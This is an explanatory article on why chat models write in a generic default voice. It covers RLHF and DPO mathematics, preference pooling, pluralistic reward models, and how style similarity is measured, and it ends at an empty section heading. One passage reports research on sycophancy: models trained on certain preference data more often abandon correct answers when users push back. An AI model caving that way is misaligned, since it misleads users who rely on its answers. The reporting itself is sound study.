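# Aligning a Language Model to One Person's Voice: Pooled Preferences, Data Costs and Learning from Demonstrations

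## How a language model acquires its default voice

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. They can imitate many styles when a user names one. Otherwise, they write in a default voice, which readers have learned to recognize and which belongs to no particular person. A small field of research tries to replace this default with the voice of one user.

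The gap is easy to see in email. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, let people edit or rewrite drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4. For an email to a friend about a recent film, GPT-4's draft recommended *Inception*, a "mind-bending thriller" with "top-notch" acting, and included a line about looking forward to catching up soon. The participant discarded the draft and wrote about *Tenet* instead, using the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?" and admitting to watching it three times without following the plot. Another participant had to write to a professor about a mentorship application. GPT-4's draft included "hope this finds you well" wording and several paragraphs asking for general advice. The participant kept the subject line and the polite tone, but cut the compliments and asked only which of a few named faculty members were taking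 students that summer.

Voice means the recurring choices of wording, syntax, punctuation, tone and structure that mark a text as one person's. Both participants' emails are demonstrations, which are texts that a user wrote, or corrected until satisfied, to show the wanted output for a given prompt (the request that the model receives). The default voice also has recurring choices. In the study, GPT-4 overused words such as "appreciate", "greatly", "understanding" and "message" compared with models tuned on participants' demonstrations.

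### Pretraining and example answers

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The developerbrings this about by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is all public. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and academic PDFs. Pretraining text comes from a vast number of authors, most of whom never had a chatbot in mind. Developers filter and weight the text for quality, but at this stage nobody compares two answers to a request.

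The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. We can treat this model as a policy, written π(y|x), which gives the probability that the model produces output y when the prompt is x. Every later stage of training changes this distribution.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of those stages. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and had them write answers to prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then raised the probability of those answers. The training set held 12,725 prompts, 11,295 written by contractors and 1,430 by customers. Ouyang and colleagues also call the answers demonstrations, but "example answers" is a less misleading name, because a contractor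 who answers a stranger's request is not showing how that stranger writes. The answers had a median length of only 18 tokens for contractors' own prompts and 39 for customers', which is too short to show much of anyone's voice.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

Next, for each of 33,207 training prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs, most of them sampled from the fine-tuned models. A ranking of four outputs yields 6 preference pairs (two outputs for one prompt, with one marked as better), and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the whole set contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. This stage adds the contractors' judgment but none of their prose, because they could only choose among drafts that a model had already written.

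It was also the judgment of a particular group. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. InstructGPT hedged too much, sometimes listing several possible answers to a question with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from the instructions, which told contractors to reward "epistemic humility".

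A reward model turns the pairs into scores. It is a network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number, the reward r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that output y₁ beats output y₂:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises an output's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model until the outputs that contractors picked tend to score higher than the ones they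 rejected. The formula includes the prompt and the output but not the person judging, and this omission has large consequences for style.

### Optimizing against the score

In the last stage, the developer samples outputs from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,144 further customer prompts and no new human labels. The whole procedure, from collecting human judgments to training the policy on the reward model's scores, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

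Left alone, the process would push the policy toward any text that happens to score well, including text unlike anything the reward model had learned to judge. Developers therefore keep a fixed copy of the model, the reference model π_ref (for InstructGPT, the model after SFT), and charge the policy for straying from it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

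J is the quantity to maximize. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over prompts x from a pool p and outputs y that the policy produces for them. The fraction is the output's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm of this fraction is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so the second term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient α sets how strongly the penalty counts, and a small α allows large changes from the reference model.

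This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in the following form (they write β for α):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here π* is the best possible policy, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The probability π* gives each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/α), then rescaled by Z(x).

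Suppose a model can open an email in only two ways, with a stock greeting or a blunt one, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the blunt greeting earns one point more reward, its probability rises only to 23% with α = 1, but to 94% with α = 0.2. The central difficulty in replacing a default voice is that the reference model's probabilities multiply the effect of everything learned later, so a phrase it gives almost no probability needs either a very large reward or a very small α to become likely.

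Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip both steps and train the policy directly on preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^w,\,y^l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

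The average is now over preference pairs, where yʷ is the winning output and yˡ is the losing one. Each term inside the brackets measures how much more likely an output has become since training began, scaled by α. The loss falls as the winning output's term increases relative to the losing output's. These two scaled terms serve as the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, which follows from the exact solution above.

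### Other models as authors and judges

Newer models are trained on far more examples than InstructGPT was. Olmo 3's chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, used 2,152,112 prompts for SFT and 259,922 for DPO. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reuses both sets and keeps 1,944,341 SFT examples after removing malformed ones. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives higher counts for other developers' models, with about 4 million instruction-tuning samples for the Swiss model Apertus and over 10 million for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

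The authorship of the training data has changed more than its scale, and Olmo 3 learns much of its voice from other models. WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, supplied 302,406 of its SFT prompts, but Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers by older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For a large share of the preference pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the answer marked as better and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the other. These labels were based on model size, and nobody compared the answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, count 125,000 such pairs, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse answers from the outputs of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Human taste still enters through the developers, who, for instance, adjusted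 the preference data to favor shorter answers.

Traits can pass from one model to another through training data without showing in any single example. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although the preference data contained no overt examples of this behavior. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, caved 22.5 times as often as its small counterpart. When the researchers trained on the Qwen pairs alone, the student's rate was 35%, and when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it fell to 0.6%. The experiment measured behavior rather than phrasing, so it does not prove that phrasing transfers the same way. But phrasing probably transfers at least as well, because it is present in every sentence of the data.

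### At which stage the default voice appears

The best direct evidence that the default voice comes from the later stages is a comparison by Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had base models and their chat-tuned counterparts continue human-written openings at matched length, using five kinds of text, including news articles, college essays and fiction. They then measured the length of the word sequences each continuation shared with a large corpus of text from before 2023. In all five domains, the human continuations overlapped most with the corpus, followed by the base models' and then the tuned models'. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Pangram may simply miss base models' text because it was built to catch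 chatbots, but the corpus measure doesn't have that weakness and also places the base models closer to human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) supports the same conclusion, reporting that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to human English.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports a contrary result. It finds no statistically significant rise in stylistic divergence across four pairs of base and tuned models, and concludes that alignment training does not make divergence worse. But divergence rose in three of the four pairs, nearly thirteenfold in one. With so few models and so much scatter, the null result is weak evidence either way.

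SFT and preference training both seem to contribute. The stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) come from successive stages of OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same line. On all ten story prompts, the base model's stories were the least predictable to the finished model, those written after SFT were more predictable, and those written after DPO were the most predictable. Some of this is because any model can easily predict its own output. A cleaner test used the OLMo-2 base model to measure how surprising stories from Zephyr, a separate model family, were per token. Stories written after SFT were 24.9% less surprising than those from Zephyr's base model, and stories written after DPO were 24.0% less surprising, so by this measure the whole drop had already happened at SFT. Bland example answers may flatten a model's prose as much as the preference judgments that people usually blame.

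Language models also don't share a single default voice. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B used no em dashes in about 9,200 words of essays, while OpenAI's tuned model used 14 per thousand words. The Llama base model had used four in about 8,200 words, too few to show much about what tuning removed. The difference between the two companies' finished products is clearer, and it suggests that particular features of a default voice depend on each developer's choices.

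### Adjusting a finished model for one person

In *Personalization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between fitting a model to the general public, to a type of user and to an individual. The pipeline above fits a model to the general public. Fitting to an individual is the most specific of the three, and it requires enough data from that person.

The easiest way to use such data is few-shot prompting, which puts example texts in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Shaikh and colleagues used a template that lists a person's earlier prompts, each followed by the text the person wrote for it, and then instructs the model to answer a new prompt in the same way. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

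The alternative is to change the weights, by SFT or by preference training on the person's own material. Storing a full copy of a large model for every user would be wasteful, so researchers commonly train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. This method freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. At rank 16, which Shaikh and colleagues used in their experiments, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds 131,072 numbers to the existing 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Each user can have a separate adapter on top of one shared model, and the software can switch it off when a task, such as writing code, doesn't need that person's voice.

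## Why training on many people's preferences yields nobody's voice

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person judging, so training with it can produce a style that no annotator likes best. A small invented example shows how this happens.

Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, compare emails in four styles: each annotator's own and a bland one. Each annotator ranks their own style first and the bland style second, and is indifferent between the other two. When they compare a bland email with one in A's style, A votes for A's style, and B and C vote for the bland email. The bland style therefore wins 2/3 of its comparisons with each personal style. When they compare A's style with B's, A and B each vote for their own and C picks at random, so each style wins half the time.

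One set of rewards fits all these results exactly. The personal styles tie with one another, so they need equal rewards, and the bland style needs a lead that gives it a 2/3 chance of winning:

$$\sigma(r_{\text{bland}} - r_{\text{personal}}) = \tfrac{2}{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{bland}} - r_{\text{personal}} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The developer trains a policy on these rewards, starting from a reference model that uses all four styles equally often. The exact solution from the previous section multiplies each style's probability by exp(reward/α), so the bland style becomes exp(ln 2/α) = 2^(1/α) times as likely as each of the others. With α = 0.1, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, so it makes up 1,024/1,027, or 99.7%, of the outputs, although it is nobody's first choice. A's style appears in about one email in a thousand.

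| α | Bland style's probability relative to each personal style | Bland style's share | Each personal style's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 91.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 2 times | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 32.0% | 22.7% |

A large α softens the result, but no value of α makes the policy write more like A than like B.

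More annotators make the problem worse. If n people have the same pattern of tastes, each with their own style, the bland style beats any personal style in (n − 1)/n of judgments, or odds of n − 1 to 1. With 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the bland style would make up 49% of outputs at α = 1 and 97% at α = 0.5. This result depends on annotators ranking bland text second. If they preferred a stranger's distinctive style to a bland one, the bland style would lose every comparison.

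### What a pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what a reward model learns when its input lacks something that affected the judgments. They call the missing information hidden context, and the annotator's identity is one example. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to fit them, they prove that the learned reward ranks outputs by Borda count. This is an old voting rule, and here it amounts to the average probability that an output beats another one. With N outputs:

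$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

In the three-annotator example, the bland style's count is 2/3 and each personal style's is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 4/9. If only first choices counted, the bland style would get no votes.

Borda count is often a sensible rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks outputs by how much annotators value them on average (their average utility) when individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Style preferences don't meet that condition, because annotators disagree much more about a distinctive email than a bland one.

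Siththaranjan and colleagues' synthetic experiment has much the same structure. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its face value. A higher option is worth twice its face value to half the annotators and nothing to the rest, so average utility keeps rising up to 1. But an option at 0.79 has a Borda count of about 0.89, while one at 0.9 has only 0.50. The reward model they trained followed the Borda count closely, and so ranked the safe option above the divisive one.

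Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose three annotators each value their own style at 10 and the others' styles at 0, so each style has an average utility of 3.3. That is higher than the average for bland text if everyone values bland text at 1, but lower if everyone values it at 6. The votes are identical in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

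Hidden context has a measurable effect in real preference data. The same researchers trained reward models that output a range of scores for each text, using comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged helpfulness in half of the data and harmlessness in the other half. The text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without marking which was which. The hidden context here was the question annotators answered rather than their personal taste, but a reward model treats both the same way.

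*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides a test closer to taste. It collected 31,250 independent human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, 25 for each item. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely on answers that annotators disagreed about. Some of that drop may be a statistical artifact, since correlations shrink when the average ratings vary little, but it is still what the theory predicts for a score that doesn't depend on who is judging.

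### How optimization shrinks a minority style

The Borda ranking determines which style scores highest. How much of the output that style takes depends on the optimization step, where a minority style can lose far more than its share of votes would suggest. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. For two outputs, the exact solution reduces to:

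$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the shares of annotators who prefer the first and second outputs, respectively. The policy reproduces this split in general only if α is 1 and the reference model gives both outputs equal probability.

Suppose 40% of annotators prefer a blunt greeting to a stock one. With α = 0.1 and a reference model that uses both equally often, the blunt greeting appears 1.7% of the time. With α = 1 and a reference model that uses it 5% of the time, it appears 3.4% of the time. With α = 0.1 and the 5% reference model, it appears 0.09% of the time. The reward model is perfect in all three cases, so collecting better votes would not help.

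Xiao and colleagues looked for this skew in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by sampling two responses to each prompt. The reference model usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model split it much more evenly. This is weaker evidence about style than it seems, because a long response's probability is a product of many small numbers, so two texts in the same style can easily differ in probability by a factor of thousands. Voice depends on the total probability of all texts in a style, which the experiment did not measure.

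Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy matches the votes. The plain version made OPT-1.3B write near-gibberish. A modified version, which applies the new term only to text that the reference model finds plausible, reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% for the Llama model and 41% for OPT. But matching the votes would not help A much, because in the three-annotator example the model would still write 40% of emails in the bland style and 20% in A's own style.

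A policy trained across many users can also stop responding to differences between them. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a policy had to find out each user's preferences by asking questions. It asked eight users with different profiles, including a luthier, a doctor and an artist, the same three questions in the same order, regardless of their answers. The questions concerned hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention.

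### What annotators' choices record

The three-annotator example assumes that people rate bland text fairly highly, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they do. It describes a typicality bias, in which annotators systematically prefer familiar text to novel alternatives, and says some of the loss of variety therefore begins in the data.

With this bias, one style can take over even when annotators don't disagree. If the learned reward includes a small bonus for familiarity, ε times the logarithm of the output's probability under the reference model, the policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + ε/α. Suppose a stock greeting starts at 90% and a blunt one at 10%, and annotators consider them equally good. Setting both ε and α to 0.1 squares the probabilities, and after renormalizing, the stock greeting rises to 98.8%.

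Annotators bring other biases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists tastes for length, certain formatting habits and flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that answer style sways votes and is hard to separate from genuine preference. A reward model trained on such votes scores a popular style as if it were quality.

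People also want different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested (49% did), and some meant sourced claims by it, others expert opinion or even unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human-like a model should be, which directly affects its voice.

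When people must choose between two answers, their choice doesn't show whether they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark answers as acceptable or not, with three answers and three judges for each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers won a majority. The paper attributes this to coexisting cultural and practical points of view, but chance could also explain it. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. Under either explanation, picking a single winner on those prompts would discard an answer that most judges accepted.

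A more basic objection is that some recorded preferences may not be preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people gave answers without holding opinions. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds:

- non-attitudes, which people produce only because the task demands an answer;
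- constructed preferences, which people form on the spot and which shift with wording or context;
- measurement artifacts, such as annotators reading "helpful" in different ways;
- genuine preferences, which stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

Removing the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings from two datasets flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This evidence concerns values and harm, and the researchers accept that people often have stable preferences between two concrete outputs when one is clearly better. A choice between two competent emails in different styles is less clear-cut, so we can't assume that those preferences are stable.

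The bland style would still dominate if many of the votes were random. If half of the judgments in the three-annotator example were coin flips, it would win 7/12 of its comparisons instead of 2/3, and with α = 0.1 it would make up 91% of outputs. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not average out the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found, because it was biased in one direction.

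### Signs of flattening in finished models

*Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, as summarized by *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), also found that Llama base models imitated human text better than the tuned versions. The study compared human writing with models' continuations on 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. Tuned models used present participial clauses (as in "she left, closing the door") two to five times as often as people, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

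Tuned models also weaken the voice in text that already has one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revising human drafts of essays cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while people's own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when making minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. Fewer pronouns meant less first-person argument from experience, which is much of what makes an essay sound like its author. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT favors nouns over verbs and varies its style less than people do from one kind of text to another.

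Jiang and colleagues measured how similar answers were within and across models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models. They turned every answer into a vector and computed cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

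These figures need a better baseline, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. But two answers to the same request score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. In one of the original tests, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 20–32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas. This still shows some convergence, but less than the first comparison suggested. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions were machine-written.

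The similarity measure also captures little about voice. Two answers by the same model to different requests score 0.111, and two answers by different models score 0.109. The score barely depends on who wrote the text, so it mostly reflects shared topics and ideas.

### Other explanations for the default voice

Frequencies in the pretraining text could explain part of the sameness. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers involved a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be reflecting human habit. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that human writers differed from one another more than each differed from any language model, as if the models were average writers. The earlier work in this line largely used base models, so some averaging seems to happen before preference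 training. But models use participial clauses at several times the human rate, and frequency alone can't explain that, because a model that reproduced human frequencies would use them about as often as people do.

The example answers used for SFT are a stronger alternative explanation, because the OLMo-2 stories had already become less surprising at that stage. The habits of the contractors or models that wrote those answers also explain a word like "palpable" better than pooled votes do, since the word is hardly a compromise between many tastes. Those habits would also explain why models remain distinguishable. In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, a classifier choosing among humans and six models was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

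Developers also choose a character for their models, and can push the voice toward warmth or caution regardless of what annotators prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point to Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against a short list of written principles, and criticize how little say the public has had in those principles.

Models lose some variety even on tasks where taste plays no part. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models tasks in which every option should have been equally likely, and they returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces this to instruction tuning.

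Pooled preferences are therefore probably one cause among several. They explain well why a default voice is inoffensive and why preference training does not restore the variety that SFT removed. The example answers probably explain more of that voice's particular habits. None of these studies isolated the effect of pooling by changing only the number and variety of annotators while keeping the example answers, written principles and reference model the same.

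### Keeping several reward functions

If a single reward function blends everyone's tastes, a developer could keep several. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a small collection of reward functions r₁ to r_k, with weights w₁ to w_k that add up to 1. For any two outputs, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first should equal the share of annotators who prefer it, written p*. They call the collection ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared gap is at most ε:

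$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] - p^*(x,y_1,y_2)\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In the three-annotator example, one reward function per annotator, each with weight 1/3, exactly reproduces the bland style's 2/3 win rate. The ties between personal styles are slightly off, because each function has to rank one of the other two annotators' styles above the other. If the functions break these ties evenly, the average squared gap over the six pairs is about 0.014, compared with 0.18 for the best single ranking.

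The single Bradley-Terry reward predicts these votes perfectly because it outputs probabilities. Using several reward functions helps in the next step, when the developer trains a separate policy on each one. Each of the three policies can favor one annotator's style, whereas the single reward leads to one bland policy.

Finding a perfectly calibrated collection of functions is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a collection can achieve an error of ε with a number of functions proportional to 1/ε. Their method adds functions one at a time. It trains the first to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer. It trains each later function on the remaining errors, then readjusts all the weights.

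They tested this on four datasets, with between 3,217 and 263,256 preference pairs, using reward models built on Llama 3 8B. Two to four functions beat the best possible score for a single function that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six. That benchmark is easier to beat than an ordinary reward model, which can represent an even split. The functions also differed in how they ranked 100 candidate answers to each of 50 prompts, a test that took less compute than training a full policy on each function.

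Serving several groups still falls short of serving one person, because anonymous votes don't show who wants what. Suppose 2/3 of annotators like the bland style best, the other 1/3 like it least, and everyone ranks the personal styles at random. The votes would be identical to those in the three-annotator example, even though the bland style was nobody's favorite there and is most people's favorite here. Halpern and colleagues accept that they cannot recover individual annotators' preferences and aim only to match the overall votes.

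They also keep the collection small, partly to avoid the echo chambers that extreme personalization might create, and show how to remove functions that disagree too much with the population. This precaution is reasonable for contested values, but when the goal is to match a person's voice, it could remove what makes that writer different from the rest.

A user who picks the closest of four policies gets drafts that reflect a group's taste and may include none of the user's own phrasing. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested on simulated control tasks, that learns shared directions of preference from an anonymous crowd. Even this method needs judgments from each new user before it can adapt. Fitting a reward model to one user avoids grouping users together, but that user then has to supply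 the data.

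## How far samples of a person's writing in the prompt can take a model

The easiest data for a user to supply is writing they already have. Few-shot prompting uses it without any training, so any method that takes more effort has to work better to be worthwhile. How well few-shot prompting appears to work depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity of voice, because the common measures disagree and each can reflect something other than voice.

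### Ways to measure likeness of voice

Several of the measures come from the study of disputed texts. In authorship attribution, a classifier is trained on texts by a fixed set of people and then picks the most likely author of a new text. An imitation succeeds if the classifier attributes it to the person being imitated. Authorship verification tests whether the same person wrote two texts, which is more useful when the author may not be on a known list.

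Either kind of classifier can learn topic instead of voice. If only one journalist in the set covers oil prices, the word "barrel" identifies that journalist. A survey by Wang (2026), *Authorship identification under domain shift*, collects examples. In one experiment, a classifier that used three-character sequences fell from 100% accuracy to 44.6% when researchers swapped the domains of the training and test texts. Another experiment measured AUC, here the probability that a pair of texts by one author scores higher than a pair by two authors, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.79 when the two-author pairs came from anywhere in the collection, but 0.58 when both texts in those pairs came from the same conversation and so probably shared a subject.

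An authorship embedding turns each text into a vector, so that texts by the same author have vectors that are close together. The main example is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), a network trained on Reddit posts to produce similar vectors for posts by the same user and dissimilar vectors for posts by different users. Researchers compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The training doesn't define style, so the network can use anything that recurs in a person's posts, including their favorite subjects, to match posts to their author.

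Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, compared LUAR with other embeddings on 96 datasets. LUAR was the best at finding more texts by a given author in a large pool, scoring 78 out of 100 against 50 for StyleDistance. On a small version of this task, LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But on a task that required matching texts by style, sometimes with a decoy on the same topic, LUAR scored about 20 and StyleDistance scored 44. LUAR is therefore better at recognizing authors than at isolating style. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) found that distances between authors in a fine-tuned LUAR tracked both topic and style, but style more closely.

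How much topic matters depends on the texts. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) had an AI system heavily rewrite people's messages and checked whether LUAR could still identify who wrote them. Accuracy on personal blogs fell from 81.5% to 15%. On Reuters news, it started at 71% and barely changed. The journalists each covered a fixed beat, so LUAR was probably identifying them by subject even before the rewriting.

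Stylometric features are countable habits, such as the frequency of function words ("the", "of", "but"), punctuation marks and sentence lengths. Anyone can inspect them, but they also vary with topic. According to Wang's survey, the use of four of ten frequent function words in a Greek newspaper corpus varied significantly with the subject. The survey also shows that verification is more reliable on longer texts, so a three-line email provides little evidence for any of these methods. On a German benchmark, F1, a common accuracy score with a maximum of 1, rose from about 0.78 for texts of 25 words to nearly 1 for texts of 900 words.

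Researchers also ask a language model to judge whether two texts sound alike. This is cheap and produces an explanation, but the judge can favor one style over another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared how people and models chose between plain-prose and markdown versions of the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, the human annotators agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so they had little shared preference. GPT-4o chose markdown about as often as people did, but judges from the Gemini, Claude and Llama families chose it more often. A judge that favors markdown could underrate a faithful imitation of someone who writes in plain paragraphs.

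A model also cannot simply stand in for the user. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o and 30 people edit article summaries to suit a given audience. GPT-4o's versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the people's. Adding earlier edits to the prompt improved the next summary after one round when GPT-4o played the user, but produced no significant improvement with 13 real people.

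Human readers matter most in the end, but their judgments don't always match automated measures of style such as LUAR. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like them. The participants thought the edited texts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did. By LUAR's measure, though, the edited texts were closer to AI writing, and even to other participants' edited texts, than to the same person's unaided writing. Wang's survey gives a correlation of only 0.24 between the writers' ratings and LUAR similarity.

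People may settle for a draft once nothing in it sounds wrong, LUAR may respond to traits that no reader notices, or both. The study also didn't include friends or colleagues who know how the user writes, and theirs may be the opinions that matter most to the user.

### Five samples in four genres

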